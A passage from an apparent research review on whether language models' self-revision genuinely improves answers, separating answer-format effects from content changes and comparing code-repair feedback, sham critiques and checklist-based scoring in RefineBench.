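| 4B, MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | +7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

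ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA asks for short factual answers. In every setting that gained 4 points or more, content contributed at most 0.8 points. The 2B model on MMLU is the most misleading case, because its score rose by 8 points while its readable answers got slightly worse. Across the 12 settings where at least 5% of first drafts were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. If neither effect tended to be larger, this pattern would have a probability of about 0.2%.

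The split cannot show what the model would have answered in the drafts that the grader couldn't read. Revision's real gain for the 9B model on MMLU is 0.8 points if all 55 recovered drafts were already leading to the right answer, and the full 14.5 points if all were leading to a wrong one. The real effect could also be below 0.8, because revision may have replaced some right answers in unreadable drafts with readable wrong ones. Chen and colleagues therefore ran several further tests to find out what the unreadable drafts contained.

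### Old prompts against new ones

They kept the results from the faulty prompts for eight settings, so the same models can be compared on the same benchmarks. All figures are in points.

| Setting | Old: total | Old: format | Old: content | New: total | New: format | New: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | +4.3 | −4.0 | +0.7 | −4.7 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
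| 0.8B, MMLU | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −13.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 | +3.0 | −5.3 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −9.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +0.3 | +8.0 | +10.3 | −2.3 |
| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +5.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.3 |

The 4B model on GSM8K is the clearest example. Changes in content caused a net loss of one question in 400 with both the old and new prompts. Yet a researcher would have reported that revision does harm with the old prompts and helps a little with the new ones.

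For the 0.8B model on ARC, the content change swung from +4.3 to −4.7 points and caused the reversal. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that the format effect follows the total much more closely than the content effect does in every row. The 2B model on GSM8K also lost 9 points of content under the old prompts. Stray letters make some of the old content figures for multiple-choice tests unreliable. When the researchers asked for the final answer again on old ARC drafts that had counted as readable, the reply matched the extracted letter only 28% to 43% of the time.

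A second comparison, using the 4B model, changed only the wording of the review prompt. On MMLU, asking for a brief check raised accuracy by 10.5 points, and allowing at most two sentences of justification raised it by 11.0. Asking the model to work out the result again step by step lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. The content change was −0.5 points for the two-sentence prompt and zero for the other two. The step-by-step prompt led to longer revisions, which ran out of tokens more often, so 5% of all answers went from right to unreadable while 4% went from unreadable to right. On GSM8K, where few drafts were unreadable, all three prompts changed accuracy by a point or less. The comparison covers only two benchmarks and one model, but the MMLU result suggests another reason why studies with different review prompts disagree.

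### Asking only for the answer

If a draft already contains the answer, the model should be able to state it without a review. To test this, the researchers took each unreadable draft, added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. As a check, they did the same with 40 readable drafts per setting and required the reply to match the extracted answer at least 90% of the time. Eight settings passed, and the following table shows their results as counts, converted from percentages.

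| Setting | Unreadable drafts | Right after the short request | Right after full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 52 | 33 | 10 |
| 9B, MMLU | 79 | 52 | 55 |
| 4B, MMLU | 75 | 31 | 42 |
| 9B, MATH | 87 | 34 | 41 |
| 4B, MATH | 74 | 28 | 32 |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 30 | 8 | 14 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| 4B, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On GSM8K, the short request recovered 63.5% of the 52 unreadable drafts, while full revision recovered only 19.2%. Chen and colleagues present this as their most striking example. However, the new prompts left only 12 unreadable drafts in that setting, so the 52 must come from the old prompts, under which revisions often ran out of tokens too. The result shows how badly the old revision procedure worked, but it is weaker evidence about a well-designed review.

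The other seven settings are more informative. Together they have 378 unreadable drafts. The short request, a 32-token continuation, recovered 166 of them, 86% as many as the 193 that full revision recovered with up to two rounds of review. Some of these answers will have been lucky guesses, since a random letter would be right for about 19 of the 75 drafts from the 4B model on MMLU.

The researchers had decided to call the recovery a matter of format only if the short request did at least 80% as well as revision. With the 4B model, it fell below that threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Revision seems to have done more there than restate an existing answer, perhaps because it let the model finish reasoning that the limit had cut short. The researchers changed how their program read the replies after looking at its failures, and they describe this test as exploratory.

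### Forcing a readable answer

The strongest test eliminated unreadable answers. The researchers left every draft and revision unchanged, added a request for the final answer, and then blocked every token that couldn't be part of a valid answer. The model could write only an option letter for multiple-choice questions and only digits and a few number signs for GSM8K. They did this in 14 settings, leaving out MATH and TriviaQA because their answers take too many forms.

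All the answers were now readable, so any remaining gain had to come from a difference between the answers given after the draft and after the revision. For the 9B model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Forcing a readable answer cut the gap between the total gain and the content change by 67%, from 13.75 to 4.5 points. The table shows the six settings in which at least 8% of first drafts had been unreadable.

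| Setting | Unreadable drafts | Original change | Change with forced answers | Content change | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MMLU | 14.3% | +2.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 | 85% |
| 2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −0.3 | −2.3 | 81% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 75% |
| 9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +5.3 | +0.8 | 67% |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% | +7.0 | +2.5 | 0 | 64% |
| 4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | +4.8 | 0 | 55% |

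The median is 71%, which the paper attributes to eight settings, though it matches these six. The gap closed completely for the 2B and 4B models on ARC, where only about 5% or 6% of drafts were unreadable.

The two larger models still gained about 5 points on MMLU with forced answers, and the cause is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that revision may have improved some of the answers in unreadable drafts, which the content figure leaves out. They also suggest that forcing an answer may have affected the result, because it adds a new prompt. A model that has to name a letter halfway through its reasoning may pick one it would have rejected a few lines later. In that case the remaining gain would come from the extra computation used to finish the solution, and could occur without the model finding any error.

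A readable answer can still come from an incomplete solution. Zhang used a separate eight-token prompt to get answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K. All but 2 of the 1,319 first answers were readable, but 650 of the first drafts had hit the limit on reasoning tokens. Revision then repaired 27 answers and broke 31, but many of these answers came from unfinished reasoning.

### Where the answers really changed

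TriviaQA is the main exception among the larger models. The 4B model gained 3.3 points there, 3.0 of them from content. The paper's figures imply that revision repaired about 13 answers and broke one, a split very unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues count the 9B model as a second exception, but its content gain was only 0.7 points, or roughly 13 repairs and 10 breaks, which could easily happen by chance.

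In the programming tests, every answer was readable, and revision changed accuracy by −0.6 to +2.4 points. The largest gain was four problems out of 164. In the other tests, the 4B, 9B and 12B models almost never replaced one readable answer with another.

The two smallest models behaved differently.

| Setting | Readable answers that changed | Content change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | 17.2% | −4.7 |
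| 0.8B, MMLU | 19.9% | −2.3 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | 4.5% | +1.0 |
| 2B, ARC | 7.5% | −5.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | 7.4% | −2.3 |
| 2B, GSM8K | 15.5% | −2.3 |

On the same three benchmarks, the 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1% of their readable answers. The small models' changes mostly did harm. On ARC, the 2B model corrected about one readable answer and made about 17 wrong. So the format effect doesn't explain all the damage that earlier studies reported, because revision can also spoil a weak model's readable answers.

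It is less certain that size is the reason. Treating each question as a separate observation, the researchers estimated that the odds of a harmful change were 21 times as high for the two small models, with a tiny p-value. But the comparison included only four models. Four models can be divided into two pairs in just three ways, so a test that treats each model as one observation can't produce a p-value below one third, a limit acknowledged in the paper.

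### Repeating the If-or-Else experiment

Li and colleagues' If-or-Else prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.2 points, and by 3.6 with the final decision step. They used the June 2023 release, which OpenAI withdrew in September 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the original model. Chen and colleagues instead ran the prompts and extraction rule from the published code on two Qwen3.5 models and 400 GSM8K questions.

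| Model | First draft | If-or-Else | With final decision | Unreadable, first / final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 13.0% / 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 4.5% / 6.0% |

The 4B model lost one question overall, with no content change. The 9B model lost five, gaining two right answers from content changes but losing seven to format. The extraction rule caused much of the problem. It looks for the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen models also use to mark headings, so the program could extract a heading instead of the answer or miss the answer altogether.

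The final decision step depends on the same rule, because it runs only when the two extracted answers differ. A misread answer can therefore trigger it even if the model kept the same answer when revising.

This result shows that the gain doesn't carry over to these two models, but it is weak evidence about whether the original gain was real. The code gives the format instruction in both the first prompt and the review, so GPT-3.5 didn't receive clearer instructions the second time. Li and colleagues published accuracies but not the share of unreadable answers, so we can't tell how much of their 2.2-point gain from the review was a change in format. Chen and colleagues overstate the gain they failed to reproduce, because they credit the review prompt with the full 3.6 points, which the original procedure achieved only with its final step.

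### Gemma and two much larger models

Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern as the larger Qwen models, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to the Qwen family. Revision raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on MATH and 4.0 on MMLU, but changed no answers that were already readable.

The researchers also tried two models far too large for their own computer, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses about 55 billion for each token. They used both through a free online service, which dropped Hy3 partway through the MMLU run.

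| Setting | Questions | Unreadable first drafts | Both answers readable | Total change | Content change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3, GSM8K | 200 | 28% | 72% | +8.0 | 0 |
| Hy3, MMLU | 153 | 49% | 51% | +27.5 | 0 |
| Nemotron, GSM8K | 200 | 22% | 74% | +9.0 | 0 |
| Nemotron, MMLU | 200 | 32% | 64% | +17.5 | 0 |
| Nemotron, MATH | 200 | 38% | 60% | +15.5 | 0 |

A gain of 27.5 points with no change in content shows how misleading a before-and-after table can be. But four of these five settings fail the paper's threshold, which excludes any run in which a quarter or more of the drafts or revisions are unreadable. The researchers introduced that threshold after inspecting their first results, and they keep these five settings separate from the main 29.

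The threshold matters because the content change covers only questions where both the first and revised answers are readable, so the revision itself affects which questions are counted. Hard questions tend to need longer solutions, which hit the token limit more often. The remaining questions are therefore easier than average, as they were in Mirzaei's cost-matched study, and a model that gets most of them right at first has few errors to correct.

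*AhaPro* (2026), a test based on Chinese picture puzzles, shows how strong this selection can be. The model Doubao stated a preferred first answer on 216 puzzles but gave a usable final answer on only 132 of them. Its first answer was right on 113 of those 132 (86%), compared with 40 of the other 84 (48%). A study limited to puzzles with both answers would have only 19 wrong first answers in which to look for corrections.

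For the same reason, a content change of zero on half of the MMLU questions doesn't show that Hy3 can't correct itself on the other half. Chen and colleagues interpret the five results as a sign that format effects grow with model size. They also note that the larger models may write more, in which case a length limit that suits a 4B model would cut them off more often. Rerunning the larger models with enough tokens to finish would separate the two explanations. The forced-answer test would also help, but the researchers applied it only to the Qwen models.

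### Strict graders and rival extraction programs

Graders also often read a right answer correctly but reject it for its form, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based graders, in which 38.5% of the answers were right. In another audit, four versions of widely used maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten right answers.

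A grader's strictness about notation may affect measurements of revision less than unreadable answers do. Chen and colleagues regraded their MATH results with an algebra program that recognises equivalent expressions. For the 4B model, regrading changed the mark from wrong to right on 92 of the 326 questions with two readable answers, and from right to wrong on none. The content change stayed the same for all three models they checked, because the original grader had been equally strict with drafts and revisions. The strictness would no longer affect both equally if the review prompt led the model to use a different notation in its revisions.

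The same problem affects other before-and-after comparisons. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards right answers to checkable problems. One pair, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 500 ARC questions, and three extraction programs graded the same outputs. The program that accepted only answers inside a box command showed a gain of 30.6 points from training. One that also accepted letters in the text showed a gain of 1.0, and one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8. Across four pairs of 7B models, a change in format accounted for 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. For a single 32B pair, the share was only about 2%, so the size of the problem has to be measured each time. Lyu recommends grading the stored outputs again with a second extraction program, which needs no new text from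 the model and would work equally well for drafts and revisions.

Unreadable answers are rare for some models and common for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to read 21.8% of MMLU answers from the 3B Llama-3 model and 0.1% from the 27B Gemma-3 model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the rates were 47.4% and 1.3%. In *MatSciBench*, extraction errors explained only 3.3% of the cases where revision made a correct answer wrong, and about the same share of the cases where it corrected a wrong answer.

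Answer format may also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on GSM8K in Zhang's study, and its oddly low starting score, because missing answers counted as wrong there too. The surviving records had enough detail to count readable answers directly for only two models on that benchmark, neither of them Llama.

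## Isolating the critique: code repair from the same first draft

Programming tasks avoid much of the trouble with answer formats, because a computer can run each program and check what it does. Researchers can also give a model two kinds of feedback on the same program, either its own opinion of the code or the results of running it.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares two methods of revising code, Self-Refine and Self-Debug. Seven models wrote a first program for each task in three Python benchmarks, giving 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and each method then revised the same first program once. Self-Refine relies on the model's own criticism. Self-Debug, as the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes it, adds the model's explanation of its code and the results of unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its output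 with the expected one.

| Method | Accuracy rose | No change | Accuracy fell | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 |

Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed, and it used more extra tokens. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, although combinations that share a model or a benchmark aren't independent. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* likewise found that Self-Refine did not reliably improve programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program.

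Starting both methods from the same program removes one source of random variation. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems. If each method wrote its own first drafts, the difference between the two sets' scores would have a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points before any revision, which is more than half of the largest gain in the table. The standard deviation would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and never solved others.

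Even when revisions start from the same draft, they may succeed only because the model gets another attempt. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five first programs for each task and then tried to repair the failures. Repair was 36 times as likely on tasks where at least one of the other first programs had passed. A fresh attempt would have had a reasonable chance on those tasks too, so a successful repair there is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

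### Why the sampling method needs the tests too

Unit-test results are outside feedback, so Self-Debug's gains are not self-correction in the strict sense. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated* (2025) similarly argues that earlier gains obtained with the official tests do not show how well models debug by themselves.

Tests can raise accuracy even if the model never reads the error messages. If the tests catch every wrong program, the model with a 60% chance of solving each problem can rewrite only the programs that failed. It then fixes 60% of the remaining 40%, which raises accuracy to 84%, whereas rewriting every program from scratch would leave accuracy at 60%. The tests keep the model from replacing correct programs with wrong ones, much as the answer labels did in the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

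Fresh sampling with the same tests would also reach 84%. A fair comparison therefore lets the sampling method run its programs on those tests and keep one that passes. *FLARE* (2026), a study of a more detailed repair method, includes a similar baseline that generates ten independent solutions and keeps the one that passes the most public tests (those available during the search). However, refinement in that study can run for up to five rounds with up to ten candidates per round, so the number of candidates isn't equal.

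Other settings have to match as well. *Beyond Passing Tests* discusses a 2026 study in which repair used tokens more efficiently than resampling, but the repairs ran at temperature zero and the fresh samples at 0.8. The review found no budget-matched study among those that revise code to improve qualities such as speed or security. These studies compared the last version with the first.

### Controls for a critique

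Researchers can test whether a critique's content helps by comparing it with three simpler conditions, each giving the model a little more than the one before.

| Condition | What the model sees | Explanation ruled out if the real critique does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The question | Any second attempt would have done as well |
| Second look | The question and the draft | Seeing the draft again was enough |
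| Sham critique | The question, the draft and a comment with no relevant content | Any comment of similar length and form would have done as well |
| Real critique | The question, the draft and a critique of it | – |

The last three conditions should start from the same drafts, and all four should have the same tests and budget. The budget matters because removing the critique can also remove model calls, as it did with nearly a third of them in Bilal and colleagues' experiment without a critic.

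A sham critique can be a critique written for another draft or a general remark such as "check your work carefully". A critique written for another draft looks convincing, but it may lead the model to try to fix errors that don't exist. The real critique could then produce better repairs than the sham only because the sham did harm. A general remark is less likely to mislead the model, but it also looks less like a real critique, so testing both is useful.

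The task also has to leave room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) applied these controls to training data. One model was trained with real critiques, one with critiques of unrelated problems, and one with a fixed sentence in place of each critique. All three scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on GSM8K. The original model had already scored 85.3%, so that benchmark couldn't show whether the critiques' content mattered.

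### Graph colouring and code repair in 2023

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, ran an early test of this kind on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 tried 100 small networks, with up to 15 rounds of feedback on each.

| Procedure | Networks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16 |
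| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 1 |
| A reliable checker says only that the answer is wrong | Nearly 40 |
| The checker names one error | Nearly 40 |
| The checker lists every error | Nearly 40 |
| 15 independent answers, from which the checker picks | 40 |

Detailed, accurate feedback did no better than an instruction to try again, and neither did better than independent answers. The reliable checker seems to have helped by recognising a right answer when one appeared. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers, it produced a right colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but it never recognised one, and usually invented an error and kept revising.

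The experiment used 100 networks, so it could have missed a difference of several points between the kinds of feedback. It also tested only one model, now more than three years old, on one type of puzzle.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared code repair with fresh sampling. Both methods had the same unit tests and the same number of programs, and a problem counted as solved if any program passed. On the APPS benchmark, GPT-4 did best with many varied first drafts and few repairs of each. Ten drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh programs. Counting programs leaves out the tokens used to write critiques, but the general pattern was the same when the researchers counted tokens.

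To test the critiques more directly, they also took 40 of GPT-4's failed programs and collected two critiques of each from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each critique. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's critiques and 52.6% of the time with human ones. The failed programs and the repairing model were the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the critiques. On inspection, 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

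The content of a critique can therefore matter a great deal in code repair, even though it made no visible difference in graph colouring. This may be because a human programmer can suggest a different approach, while a list of clashing points gives little guidance on how to recolour the rest of the network.

### Retrying with and without a critique

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared retrying alone with retrying after a critique in newer models. Open-weight models had up to ten attempts at each problem. They retried without a critique, with their own critique, or with critiques from whichever of the study's thirteen models helped them most. In every condition, a checker ended the process at the first correct answer. The table shows the average gain from the first attempt to the tenth, in points.

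| Task | No critique | Own critique | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (rule-learning puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Models made most of their gain even without their own critique. The critique added between 1.5 and 6.0 points, with the two largest additions on Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, where the critic also saw detailed reports from the checker, such as which test had failed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the checker rather than the model's criticism. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best critic for each model after seeing the results.

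Luck in the first draft can distort a comparison. On ARC-AGI1, final accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the model's own critique than without one. But the table's figures imply that accuracy was already 3.2 points higher on the first attempt, before the model had written any critique.

### Placebo feedback in code repair

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) comes closest to using the full set of controls. The study tested three small coding models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on two Python benchmarks. It selected 290 cases, each pairing a task with a model whose eight earlier programs for that task had all failed the public tests. The model made four new attempts in each condition. A case counted as solved if any attempt passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that never appeared in the prompts.

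| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| A failed program | 8 |
| A failed program and general advice | 11 |
| Failed test cases without the program | 15 |
| A failed program and its failed test cases | 26 |

The fairest test of whether the feedback's content matters compares the last condition, real test cases, with general advice. Both conditions used the same program, instruction and number of bullet points in each round. The real test cases led to a solution 22 times when the advice did not, and the reverse happened 7 times. This difference was statistically significant, so the model used the content of the feedback.

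Even so, repair with real test cases only tied with fresh attempts. Showing the model its failed program hurt its performance, and the test cases roughly offset that harm. The tie is more striking because İşcan kept only cases that eight fresh attempts had already failed to solve. But the prompts with code were more than three times as long as those for fresh attempts, and their length may explain some of the harm. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the difference between real test cases and general advice was also reversed.

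The feedback came from tests, so these results don't show whether a model's own critique would have helped. A follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested prompts based on patterns in earlier errors. On 40 hard cases, these prompts led to 10 programs that passed the public tests, and a version with the content removed led to 12. The sample is too small to show that the two were equally good.

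*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) measures repair and damage separately by starting from both wrong and right programs. For each of 27 Python tasks, two Qwen2.5 models revised one wrong program and one right program five times each under each condition. Each number in the table is out of 135.

| Feedback with the program | Wrong programs fixed, 7B | Wrong programs fixed, 14B | Right programs broken, 7B | Right programs broken, 14B |
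|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of matched length | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Pass or fail only | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| Detailed test results | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| Old test results from a wrong program | – | – | 12 | 34 |

The models fixed only a few more programs with detailed test results than with neutral text. The difference was 5.9 points for the 7B model, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 17.0, and a single program for the 14B model. Programs were easy to fix on these tasks, partly because Gao and colleagues could include only tasks for which an earlier run had produced a correct program. Detailed test results more visibly helped the 14B model avoid breaking correct programs. It broke 4 with detailed test results and 17 with neutral text.

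The old test results work as a sham critique because they describe a real error that the current program doesn't have. The 14B model broke 34 correct programs when given these results. Its rate of breaking correct programs was 22.2 percentage points higher than with current results, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one task, the program had to encode text by shifting each letter by 4 places. An earlier version had shifted them by 12, and the 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs when given that version's test results.

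Giving the model current test results didn't always keep correct programs correct over several rounds. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues made the 7B model revise its programs three times whether or not they passed. With current results, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%, so counting programs that were correct in any round would have hidden the drop.

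### Critiques that models ignore or follow without success

A good critique can fail because the model ignores it, or because the model follows it and still gets the answer wrong. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish between these failures. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately on 4,181 olympiad maths problems, using several copies of the model gpt-oss-120b.

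They compared two designs. In a pipeline, one copy of the model plans, another solves and a third reviews the solution. In a shared discussion, three copies work on one candidate answer and all have to approve it. In the pipeline, 86.1% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4% of warnings in the discussion. Yet the pipeline fixed far fewer of its wrong first answers.

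| What happened to a wrong first answer | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Critique ignored | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Revision attempted, but still wrong | 40.2% | 48.1% |

The pipeline changed its answer after 33.6% of useful critiques, compared with 93.5% for the discussion. Ignored critiques don't explain the whole gap, because when they are left out, the pipeline still fixed only about 21% of the remaining wrong answers and the discussion about 35%. The two designs also differ in what each participant sees and who has to approve an answer, and the discussion used about 50% more tokens.

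The solver ignored more critiques after each of two changes to the pipeline, but accuracy fell after only one of them. When the researchers required the solver to acknowledge each critique, the share of ignored critiques rose from 48.8% to 79.2%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could evidently acknowledge a comment and keep its answer. When they instead placed the critique directly in the solver's working text, accuracy rose slightly from the original 85.2% to 86.3%, even though the solver ignored 69.8% of critiques.

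A high rate of uptake can also mean that the model accepts wrong criticism. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a right answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the discussion kept it only 71% of the time. GPT-4 was even less discerning in Stechly and colleagues' experiment, where it changed the colours as told for 94% of the real errors the checker named and 94% of the errors the researchers had made up.

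Models don't necessarily follow better critiques more closely. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had small and large models criticise the same pieces of writing. A model acting as judge rated the larger critics' comments higher, but on average the revising model followed them only slightly more closely and improved its text only slightly more. Giving the same comments to a larger revising model had a much clearer effect on both.

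In the August 2026 code study, too, test results helped only when models acted on the failures and revised their code effectively. Some models hardly respond to failed tests. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, between 38% and 49% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts.

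## Rewording and real improvement: checklist scoring in RefineBench

A computer can check a program by running it or a number by comparing it with an answer key, but an essay or a legal analysis has no single correct wording to match, so researchers ask a person or another language model to judge it. The judge may prefer a revision because it is longer or smoother, even if it makes the same points as the draft.

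### Preference scores in Self-Refine

Self-Refine's largest gain, GPT-4's rise from 25.4% to 74.6% on dialogue responses, came from a judgement of this kind. The two figures add up to 100% because they are shares of the same comparisons. The judge chose the revision about three times as often as the draft, which doesn't mean that quality nearly tripled. A judge with no preference would have chosen each 50% of the time.

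Madaan and colleagues also judged 150 pairs per task themselves, blind to which method had produced each text. For dialogue, they preferred the revision in 47.6% of cases and the draft in 19.7%, and had no preference in the rest. In one of their examples, a user is interested in table tennis. The draft says it's a good way to socialise and stay active. The revision adds that the sport needs quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before. The revision is both more informative and longer, so a judge could prefer it for either reason.

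In some tasks, such as writing acronyms, better wording is a real improvement. GPT-3.5's acronyms scored 41.6% in a single pass, 48.0% when it revised them without feedback and 56.4% when it revised them with specific feedback. Preference is a reasonable measure here because an acronym that is easier to pronounce is a better acronym, but it is a much weaker measure of whether a legal analysis has covered another issue.

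### How RefineBench scores an answer

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the overall preference with a separate checklist for each problem. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including mathematics (32%), humanities and social science (19%) and law (14%). The problems come from Korean university essay tests, the California bar exam, Stanford mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

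A few problems came with marking criteria. For most of the others, three language models wrote yes-or-no items from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers edited those items. Under the instructions, items had to cover specific facts, steps or conclusions, not general qualities such as whether an answer is clear or fluent. GPT-4.1 applied each item to the reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 1.1% of items that the reference answer failed. Experts with doctorates later judged 821 of 854 sampled items appropriate.

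Each problem has a checklist of 9.9 items on average. GPT-4.1 reads the problem, the model's answer and the checklist, and replies "Yes" or "No" to each item. An answer passes only if every reply is "Yes". The researchers also record the share of items satisfied, which gives partial credit.

A model answers each problem and can then revise its answer up to four times. In the unaided mode, the model is prompted to continue refining, or to stop if there is nothing left to refine. In the guided mode, the prompt lists the checklist items that the last answer failed, reworded from questions into instructions. For example, "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…".

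### Small unaided gains and large guided ones

The table shows scores in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Pass, first answer | Pass, unaided | Items, first answer | Items, unaided | Pass, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 91.4 |
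| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%, the highest unaided score. Lee and colleagues report changes of +1.7 for GPT-5 and −0.1 for DeepSeek-R1, which differ slightly from what the scores in the table imply. No model gained more than 2.6 points. Gemini's gain is a net 18 problems out of 1,000, which would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 85 problems had switched between pass and fail.

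The pass rate and the share of checklist items satisfied can move in opposite directions. After revision, Gemini passed more problems but satisfied a slightly smaller share of items. DeepSeek-R1's share of satisfied items fell by more than 10 points, but its pass rate hardly changed because most of the affected answers were already failing. Most of the fall came between its second and third answers, when 19.1% of all items went from satisfied to unsatisfied and 8.1% went from unsatisfied to satisfied. Measured by item, the damage rate was 43% and the repair rate was 14%.

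It isn't clear why DeepSeek-R1 lost so many items. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, and in one example the reasoning was mainly about whether the previous answer needed changes. If the model then wrote a shorter answer or only the changed part, the judge would have marked the missing points as failures, even if the model hadn't rejected them.

GPT-5's guided score is also odd, since several weaker models did better. Its guided answers satisfied 81.1% of items on average and passed 79.0% of the time, so the failed answers must have satisfied only about 10% of items. For Gemini and Claude, the same calculation gives about 70%. Such a low figure suggests that many of GPT-5's answers were missing or cut off, perhaps by the 10,000-token limit. If so, some of its unaided gain may also come from a change in format, as in the tests with short answers.

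All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Lee and colleagues caution that other prompts or a higher token limit might change the results.

### How much the guidance gives away

Guided refinement tells the model what the judge checks for, so it isn't self-correction. Lee and colleagues also showed models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, up from 31.3% unaided, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, up from 4.6%. The researchers conclude that these models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting.

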